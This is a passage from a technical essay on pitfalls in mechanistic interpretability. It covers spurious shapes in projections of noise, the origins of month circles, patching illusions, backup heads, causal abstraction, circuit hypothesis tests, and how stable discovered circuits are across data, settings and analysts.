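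Something important may still have happened at the bend. But the analyst would need other evidence, such as a sudden change in what the network gets right, because the bend would appear even if nothing important had happened.

### Any picture you like from noise

Unlike PCA, some methods search for interesting shapes, and with many dimensions and few points they can find nearly any pattern. For example, they can find a direction that separates 600 reviews by labels assigned by coin toss. For 100 activations of 768 random numbers each, there is almost always a direction that gives whatever 100 scores you choose, so a plot along two such directions can arrange the 100 points into a circle, three clusters or any other shape.

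The separation is also noticeable. If the chosen scores form two equal clusters and the direction has length one, the clusters lie at about +2.6 and −2.6, while a typical direction would give a single cloud with a standard deviation of 1.

Peter Bickel, Gil Kur and Boaz Nadler studied the general case in 2018. If the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of points, then for any distribution, some projection of pure noise comes close to it. If the two grow in proportion, only some shapes are possible. When there are far more points than dimensions, every projection looks like the same bell curve. Directions that use only a few of the original dimensions also give bell curves, so restricting the search to those gives some protection.

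This matters for the circle of months because some analysts train a probe to output each month's position on a circle. With twelve average activations in 768 dimensions, the probe can fit any order perfectly, including alphabetical order. It might also do well on new texts by memorizing a position for each month, as probes did with random part-of-speech tags. A fairer test is to train the probe on eleven months and see where it puts the twelfth. If the circle is real, a probe trained on calendar order should put April between March and May, but there is no reason to expect one trained on alphabetical order to put April next to August.

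A plot can look shapeless even when the data has structure. Patterson and colleagues found that, for a given amount of genetic data, differences between two populations are practically undetectable below a certain size and easy to detect a little above it.

### The text behind the circle of months

The circle of months is neither noise nor an accident of plotting, and there is now a good account of where it comes from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often words occur near each other in 3.37 million articles from English Wikipedia. For every pair of words they calculated

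M = (observed − expected) / ((observed + expected) / 2)

where "expected" is how often the pair would occur together by chance. A pair that occurs together twice as often as expected has M = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For two months, M depended mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so the table was close to circulant.

Simple word embeddings learn little besides these counts. Karkada and colleagues proved that when the counts depend only on distance, the embeddings must have the wave-shaped components derived above. They then compared the predictions with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. In the word embeddings, the curve for the years had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles cover the wars that those years don't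 follow the general rule. The theory's predictions were usually wrong about the overall size of the components but right about their frequencies and relative sizes.

Karkada and colleagues also tested how much the circle depends on months occurring together. The abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the appendix they instead set the 144 table entries that pair one month with another to what chance would give, then made new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Deleting the sentences would have been a harsher test, because it would also have changed how often months occur near other words.

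The circle survived, with the months in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the months' positions can be recovered from the words that appear near them. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This is strong evidence that text statistics are enough to produce the circle. The evidence is weaker for large language models because nobody retrained one on altered text, but the close match with Gemma suggests the same cause. Analysts should therefore not treat the circle as a sign that the model derived the calendar's structure independently. The same caution applies when a model appears to represent latitude and longitude.

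Helices can have equally ordinary causes, such as the way we write numbers. Gemma 2 2B receives years one digit at a time, and Karkada and colleagues noticed that its activations for years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 were alike. Similarity that changes slowly over the centuries and also repeats every hundred years would produce one component that changes slowly and a pair that traces a circle. Plotted together, these three components would form a helix.

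### Rings in a made-up order

If text statistics explain the usual circle, researchers can look for something more by using an order that no text contains. *Context is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) did this with eight language models. A prompt told the model that the only valid order of the days began with, for example, Wednesday and then Monday. The researchers then asked questions or made neutral remarks about each day, averaged the resulting activations, and compared the distances between days with the distances around two rings, one in the new order and one in the normal order.

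In Gemma-31B, the correlation for days was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the normal order. For the months of the year, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.05. Smaller models were less consistent, and Qwen-9B's activations for the days fitted the normal order better (0.44) than the new one (0.10).

To test significance, David and Fomin shuffled the names among the activations 2,000 times for each of ten made-up orders. In the two largest models, the result with the original names was significant for every order and every concept they tried, with p at most 0.008 for concepts with seven items and below 0.001 for those with twelve.

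The p-values for seven items are higher partly because a ring looks the same when you turn it or flip it over. Seven days have 14 equivalent arrangements out of 5,040, so even a perfect ring will sometimes be matched by a shuffle. In general, the smallest possible p-value for a ring of N items is 2/(N − 1)!:

| Items on the ring | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 4 (such as the seasons) | 0.33 |
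| 5 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.017 |
| 7 (days) | 0.0028 |
| 12 (months) | 0.00000005 |

A circle of four seasons can't pass this test at all, however perfect it looks.

*Persistent homology* is a separate check for a loop that doesn't use the names. A ball grows around each point until the balls join into a ring with a hole in the middle, and the hole fills as they grow further. A hole that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes suggests a real loop. When the prompt arranged unrelated words in a ring, the longest-lasting hole in Gemma-31B lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points, compared with 2.0 times when the prompt arranged the words in a family tree. The tree scored 4.7 in Qwen-27B, so the separation is less clear there. David and Fomin treat this only as supporting evidence because there were so few points.

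To test whether the ring was closed, they also divided the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours. This ratio is 1 for a perfect ring. For twelve items on the line that Diaconis and colleagues analysed, it would be about 2.7 in the full space and 6.5 in the two-dimensional plot, so the ratio is best measured in the full space. For Gemma-31B, the ratio was 2.09 when the prompt only listed the days in a made-up order, and 1.09 when the prompt also included the rule that the first day follows the last. When the prompt mentioned those two days together without the rule, the ratio was 2.19. It is hard to explain as a plotting artefact why stating the rule closed the ring.

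Across the eight models, the fit to the new order had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how well the plotted ring avoided crossing itself, and 0.83 with how often the model correctly named the next item. The first correlation is unsurprisingly high because it compares two descriptions of the same activations. The second links the shape to behaviour, but larger models tend to do better at everything, and David and Fomin acknowledge that the correlations are not independent of model size.

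These experiments show that a ring can exist even when Wikipedia's word counts can't explain it. The ring may still come from the data, though, because the prompt lists the items in the new order.

### Moving along the curve

A model may still use a shape that comes from the data. Researchers have started to test this by moving an activation along the curve and watching the output. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the average positions for different values of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, April 2026).

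For neighbouring days, this gives little evidence about the curve. On a circle of seven days, a straight line from one day to the next is never further from the circle than 10 per cent of the radius, so it is almost the same as a curved path. Between days that are three apart, the straight line passes within 22 per cent of the radius from the centre, so those pairs can show whether the curve matters.

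In May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared the two paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the same model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. On the straight path, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single answer of the correct type.

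They also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities and correlated distances along it with distances between activations:

| Concept | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Both curves pass through the items in the same order, so the distance between two items along either curve grows with the number of steps between them. For letters and ages, fairly even spacing alone would bring the correlation close to 1.

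The steering is better evidence, though it also has a simple explanation. The curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, so we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" there. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also searched for activations that would make the output change in the natural way, and the path they found bent along the fitted curve. However, they intervened at layer 28 of 32, when most of the calculation was already over. The result supports the claim that the last few layers read the answer from positions on this curve, but it doesn't show that earlier layers add days by going round it.

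The effect of an intervention can depend heavily on the layer where it is made. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a curve for time to Llama 2-7b's activations for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Adding a point on the curve to the activation for a title often made the model give a release year closer to the chosen one. The effect was greatest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade in which the work came out. It fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Yet the curve still looked good on a plot of the later layers, and a linear probe could read the release date from them about as well as from the middle ones. The model had probably already copied the date to the position where it writes its answer.

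## Change the pattern and see whether behaviour follows

Layers rarely erase information, so it often stays readable after the network has stopped using it, as the release dates did in the later layers of Llama 2-7b. Other information is readable only because it correlates with something the network uses. To find out whether the network uses a pattern, an analyst has to change the pattern and see whether the output changes.

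### Ablation, patching and steering

*Ablation* removes part of an activation, *patching* replaces it with the same part from another input, and *steering* pushes it in a chosen direction. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. It is (3, 2) for a positive film review and (−1, −2) for a negative one, so a probe could classify the reviews from either number. But the next layer calculates its verdict as twice the left-hand number and ignores the right-hand one. For the positive review, the interventions give:

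| Intervention | Left-hand number changed | Verdict | Right-hand number changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 6 | (3, 2) | 6 |
| Ablation: set it to zero | (0, 2) | 0 | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Patching: copy it from the negative review | (−1, 2) | −2 | (3, −2) | 6 |
| Steering: subtract 5 | (−2, 2) | −4 | (3, −3) | 6 |

Ablation tests whether the network needs the number. Patching tests whether the number carries the difference between the two reviews, and steering tests whether changing it is enough to change the verdict. Zero is not always a neutral value for ablation. The left-hand number averages 1 over these two reviews, so replacing it with its average would give a verdict of 2 instead of 0.

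Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with the locations of famous buildings:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but use the saved activation in place of that component's own.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

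To patch only a direction v of length one, the analyst replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + (a − b)v

where a is the saved activation's score along v and b is the score of h.

### What to compare the effect with

Almost any large change to an activation will disturb the output, so an effect means little without a control. The usual control is a random direction of equal size, but removing directions of equal size can change the activations by different amounts. In 768 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the activations' variance, or 0.13 per cent. If a sentiment direction carries 5 per cent, removing it changes the activations far more than removing a random direction does. A fairer control moves each activation in a random direction by the same distance that removing the sentiment direction would move it.

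The analyst should also check whether the change affects unrelated behaviours. Suppose removing the sentiment direction lowers the share of correct film verdicts from 90 per cent to 65. If the removal also lowers the model's arithmetic score from 80 per cent to 58, the direction probably carries something the model needs for many tasks, or the removal has damaged the model.

A dose-response curve shows how the effect grows with the strength of the change. If the network uses the direction, small changes along it should shift the output the expected way, while small changes along random directions should do little. If the output shifts only when the change is many times larger than ordinary variation, the network may just be breaking down.

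### Visible reasoning that the answers did not need

Latent reasoning models do their intermediate work in lists of numbers, called thoughts, which they feed back into themselves instead of writing out words. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these thoughts. On puzzles about finding a path through a graph, a model called Coconut seemed to hold several candidate paths at once and gradually narrow them down. On arithmetic, another model, CODI, seemed to store intermediate results in its thoughts.

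Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small. They also trained a control model with fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so that it fed nothing back. The control showed the same narrowing of paths, and its tokens matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's thoughts did. Then they removed the thoughts, or the control's tokens, and measured accuracy in per cent:

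| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph puzzles, Coconut and CODI did just as well without their thoughts, so their answers did not depend on the visible search. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without its thoughts, but the version with mixed training stages improved.

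Aswal and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. They found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, scaled them by factors from 0 (removal) to 100, and did the same with an equal number of random directions. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy and removing random ones did not. At high strengths, however, both changed about as many answers, so testing only high strengths would have missed the difference. On the graph puzzles, removing the sensitive directions did no harm, so the models didn't need them. But the directions could still influence the answer, since amplifying them strongly changed more answers than amplifying random ones in Coconut and the control.

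*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that models almost never needed their latent thoughts on logic problems. But readable thoughts can still matter. When the thoughts were necessary, researchers could read the correct reasoning from them for up to 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers.

### A patch that wakes a dormant path

A patch can produce exactly the expected output and still mislead. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, which we can call *unread*, *dormant* and *working*:

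(unread, dormant, working) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × dormant + working

The unread number changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The dormant number is always zero, though changing it would change the output. The working number carries the input, x, to the output, so the network returns x.

Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching only the unread number gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching only the dormant number changes nothing, since it is zero in both. But the analyst can also patch along the diagonal between them, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The scores along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patched activation is

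(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This looks like a perfect result, but the patch never touched the working number. It took the difference between the inputs from the unread number and used it to push the dormant one to a value that it never has in normal operation.

A method that searches for the direction with the strongest effect can easily find such a combination. One popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as the analyst wants. Makelov and colleagues used it on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model chooses "Mary" partly by using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second.

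They looked for this signal in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier researchers had found to contribute little, and in the token's main list of numbers after that layer. The MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers feed into only 768 outputs, so there are at least 2,304 dimensions along which the hidden numbers can change without affecting the output.

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
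|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the main list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole main list | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the MLP, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer that contains it, and most of the effect depended on the unread part. Even when the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, there was a direction with a stronger effect. The direction in the main list passed the same checks, so patching a direction can also give a sound result.

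### The reply, and what remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a good direction can have an unread part too. Their example is the tiny network's working number, which has the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along what is left gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the original effect remains, so this test would class the working number as an illusion.

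That figure assumes the analyst doesn't rescale the shortened direction. If the analyst rescales it to length one, the full effect returns. The same is true of the misleading diagonal, which without rescaling keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the working number does. The test fails to separate the good direction from the bad one with or without rescaling, because only one direction affects this network's output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is not enough by itself.

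They also count a change in 4.2 per cent of answers as finding nothing. In their own experiment, about 4 per cent of answers changed for the MLP and 70 per cent for the main list. They point out that the preference score can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the score by arguing that several components often share a job, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

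A further experiment made the larger GPT-2 XL give wrong answers to factual questions, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues criticise the experiment for training and testing each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Neither thinks this MLP carries much of the position signal, and both expect directions like the diagonal to be common. Wu and colleagues regard these as ordinary facts about the geometry of networks. They may be right, but a successful patch still doesn't show that the network normally sends information that way.

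Requiring a strong effect doesn't fully prevent false findings either. *Parasite Features* reports strong effects for a rule that no competent model follows, in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and one about a woman takes "are". The patches linked a direction that separates men from women to one that controls the verb, using a mapping slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS normally allows.

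The same patching method seemed to show how Llama 3.1 8B carries the one in two-digit addition. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 on average. The model therefore hardly relied on those two dimensions, unless other components made up for their loss.

### Backup components

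In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated part of a language model, later components that were normally inactive could take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the hydra effect. GPT-2 small has backup attention heads of this kind for copying names.

Suppose a main head adds 4 to the score for "Mary". A backup head adds nothing while the main head is working, but adds 3 when it isn't.

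| Removed | Score for "Mary" | Apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | |
| Main head | 3 | 1 |
| Backup head | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 4 |

An analyst who removed one head at a time would explain only 1 of the 4 points. Removing both shows that they matter together, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs. The analyst could instead remove the main head while holding the backup head at its normal output of zero. The score then falls by all 4 points to 0, which is the correct measure of the main head's contribution. A small effect under ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little.

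### A flexible enough mapping fits anything

Sometimes the claim is that a network carries out a whole algorithm. For the sentences about Mary and John, the algorithm might first work out which name is repeated and then output the other one. *Causal abstraction* tests such a claim by making the same change in the network and in the algorithm:

1. Choose a reversible mapping that turns an activation into new coordinates, and assign some of them to a variable in the algorithm, such as which name is repeated.
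2. Run the network on two sentences and copy those coordinates from one to the other.
3. Map the result back to an activation and let the network finish.
4. Copy the variable between the same two sentences in the algorithm, and count how often the outputs agree.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm matches any network perfectly, under a few assumptions. These include that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every output is reachable from every layer. Because each activation identifies its input, the mapping can act as a lookup table, sending every swapped combination of coordinates to some activation that produces the required answer.

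In their experiments, a non-linear mapping reached 100 per cent agreement on the task with names, even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear mappings, agreement rose roughly as the network learned the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions therefore restores much of the test's value, because success then depends more on what the network has learned. The restricted test may miss little in language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat symbols do have non-linear representations.

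But linearity isn't enough, since *Parasite Features* needed only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network itself on the task, which suggests that the mapping was contributing to the score. A mapping should therefore also have to succeed on data it wasn't trained on. When Sutter's team tested a learned mapping on names that weren't in its training data, agreement was low.

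### Testing circuits against a null hypothesis

A claim about a circuit is stronger than a claim about a single direction, because a circuit is supposed to include everything that matters for a behaviour and nothing else. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns this requirement into five tests and applies them to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One circuit completes a repeated sequence (induction), one chooses the right name, one chooses a later year, and one fills in documentation for Python code.

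| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs | Don't reject | None |
| Independence | The full model's scores are unrelated to its scores without the circuit | Don't reject | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a random extra one over 90 per cent of the time | Don't reject, for any connection | Induction, Python |
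| Sufficiency | The circuit imitates the model better than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | Reject | All four, against random circuits with 30 or 90 per cent of the model's connections |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90 per cent of the time | Reject | All except Python |

Two artificial circuits with known answers passed tests of equivalence, independence and minimality. The circuits for names and years failed all three tests but were much better than random parts of the model. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the names circuit and 50 per cent in the years circuit with little loss.

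Passing the equivalence, independence or minimality test means only that the analyst found no problem, so a bad circuit might pass if the analyst tests too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test would also accept a circuit that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half.

Results can also depend on what replaces the removed parts. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with activations from an altered sentence, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit for names or the one for years. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros instead. Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that fits.

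### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that a paper should state whether its claim is causal, how the evidence is supposed to support it, and which assumptions this requires. It should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if an important one were false. For patching, the assumptions include that the circuit contains all the causal paths, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and that the score measures the behaviour in question.

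None of the ten papers examined had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. An audit of 30 papers found no such section either, but it used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it could hardly have found one in the body of a paper. The ten papers were hand-picked and coded by one person, so neither audit shows how common the problem is.

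The proposal makes sense without those counts. Lists of assumptions could easily become boilerplate, so the requirement to test one is probably the most useful part. For the film-review direction, a statement might read: "We claim the model uses this direction to judge films. We assume patching it does not activate a dormant path, and we checked this by patching the whole layer and by removing the direction's unread part. We also assume no backup component takes over when we ablate it. If one does, we have underestimated the direction's effect."

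## See whether the finding survives other seeds, data and analysts

A circuit can pass a causal test and still come out differently when someone repeats the analysis. The difference may be noise. If the first analysis used 200 sentences, another 200 would give slightly different scores. Or several explanations may fit the network equally well, and the method happened to return one of them. Using more sentences reduces the noise but doesn't help to choose between explanations that all fit.

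Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would single out one value. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you can't work out either number, however precisely you measure the sum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it answers a chosen set of questions about the network better than every other candidate, where candidates that differ only in unimportant ways count as the same. Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on the questions and the candidates as well as the network.

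### Two paths to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, two parts called A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1:

A = X, B = X, output = A or B

The usual test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and compares its output with the full network's. A stricter test also sets one part to 1 while the input is 0. If the circuit leaves that part out, the change has no effect on what the circuit predicts. The full network outputs 1 in all three situations below:

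| Circuit | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuits "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all pass the usual test. Choosing the simplest rules out "A and B", the only one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. It also leaves "A only" and "B only" tied, and no rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

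Repeating an analysis may not reveal what it missed. Suppose a network can use either part A or part B for a task, and a method removes parts one at a time, always trying A first. Removing A does no harm, but the network then needs B, so the method returns "B only" on every dataset. The results agree perfectly, even though they all miss A.

Setting single parts is enough here because it is obvious which parts to set. In a large network, a backup path may work only on some inputs, and analysts don't know in advance which interventions would expose it.

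### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. When they ran each of its circuits on its own, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

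For each of these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that its neurons could be computing. They found an average of 535.8 consistent explanations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. For example, a hypothetical neuron could have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. This neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.3 counts as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 0.7.

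Méloux and colleagues also chose two algorithms first and then searched this network's activations for the variables of each. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the activations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search began with circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

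These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the circuits probably differ by only a connection or two, and OR and AND are both rough descriptions of the same three-valued neuron. It's unclear how far the result extends to language models, which have to do many tasks with the same weights and so may allow fewer alternative explanations. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, so anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks would need a reason to think so.

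### How much a circuit changes with the data

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but it is easy to run a method again on different examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an analyst patched each connection. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by picking examples at random, with repeats allowed. This is called *bootstrapping*. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

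Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The average index across three models and three tasks was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Circuits were more alike when the researchers generated new examples (0.790) or reworded the prompts (0.799), although the rewording test covered only two of the three tasks.

Part of the variation comes from the network. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection often varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. The fast estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average.

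Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In a version of Llama with a billion parameters, one setting gave a circuit for the task with two names that shared only 1 of 14 connections with the most typical circuit. But all seven circuits for that task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, so the differences between them are a sign that the method failed and little evidence about whether several good explanations exist. The differences are harder to dismiss on a task about choosing a later year, where two circuits shared only 3 of 35 connections and each gave a different answer from the model on around 20 per cent of inputs.

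Méloux and colleagues are careful to say that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because better estimates or more data might remove some of it.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Two analysts with the same data can make different choices. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) measured how much those choices matter in brain imaging. The researchers gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions under risk. Each team had up to 100 days to use its usual methods to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analyzed the scans in the same way.

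For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of the teams reported a significant result. About 6 per cent did for each of three others, and between 21 and 37 per cent did for each of the remaining five. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a maximum possible 50 per cent.

The teams' brain maps were more alike than their conclusions, and some teams with strongly correlated maps gave opposite answers. When the researchers pooled the maps, they found support for four of the hypotheses, including three that a vote would have missed because most teams had answered "no". If circuit researchers published a score for every connection, instead of only the connections that passed a cutoff, others could pool those scores too.

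Some of the disagreement was due to error. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most others, and four of those teams had not separated the response to possible gains from general activity during the task.

### The same experiment with circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) simulated many analysts looking for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Mahale took every setting from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A simple program then turned each circuit into the sort of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "early layers, many components".

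Two analyses gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, with 41 per cent of the analyses, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the runner-up, with 28 per cent, placed it in late ones. Holding one thing constant at a time gave:

| Held constant | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed (which prompts to use) | 73.1% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
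| Altered inputs used for patching | 70.9% |
| Threshold for choosing a circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| What replaces a removed activation | 70.1% |
| Score used to evaluate the circuit | 59.4% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |

The last row makes the median overlap of 4 per cent less alarming. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and about 18 per cent of all pairs contained one of the smallest and one of the largest. Such a pair can have a Jaccard index of at most 0.001, however good both circuits are. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5 per cent of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits.

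That is still more than the 20 per cent that Mahale had set in advance as the threshold for instability. The average also includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which always led to the same statement because they involved so much of the model. At smaller sizes, 34 to 58 per cent of pairs disagreed. The test covered only one model and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

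### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) question whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. For each model and condition, the researchers extracted three circuits with ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output.

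In the largest model, the average Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Yet a circuit found with one set of words worked just as well on another set from its band. Connections that appeared in only one band also improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. An analyst who compared only the lists of connections might have concluded, on almost no evidence, that rare and common words have separate mechanisms.

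The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92 per cent right on more common words, but circuits for more common words got only 72 per cent right on rarer ones. This may be because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index (a measure of overlap) of 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

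Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable, because they were right on different examples. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict and 1 means perfect agreement. I don't think this settles the dispute. A third of those circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, so low agreement between them is unsurprising. The copying circuits all kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy, except those in the smallest model. The two studies are compatible if good circuits can often replace each other and common settings often produce bad ones.

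Even circuits that can replace each other may not share a mechanism. "A only" and "B only" give the right output for every input, so they would pass the same transfer test, but they are different paths. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the models contain redundant paths like these. Removing several circuits in a targeted way could show whether they do.

### What to repeat, and how often

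What to repeat depends on the claim. An explanation of one network doesn't have to fit another, so McCann's account of the bracket network could be right even though it failed on four others. A claim about how networks learn a task needs to be tested on other training runs. Seven of the small transformers with two cues learned both rules almost perfectly. In six of them, removing attention heads disrupted copying but had little effect on memorized answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse. The seventh didn't pass this check, although it differed only in its random seed. SAE latents also vary with the SAE's own seed.

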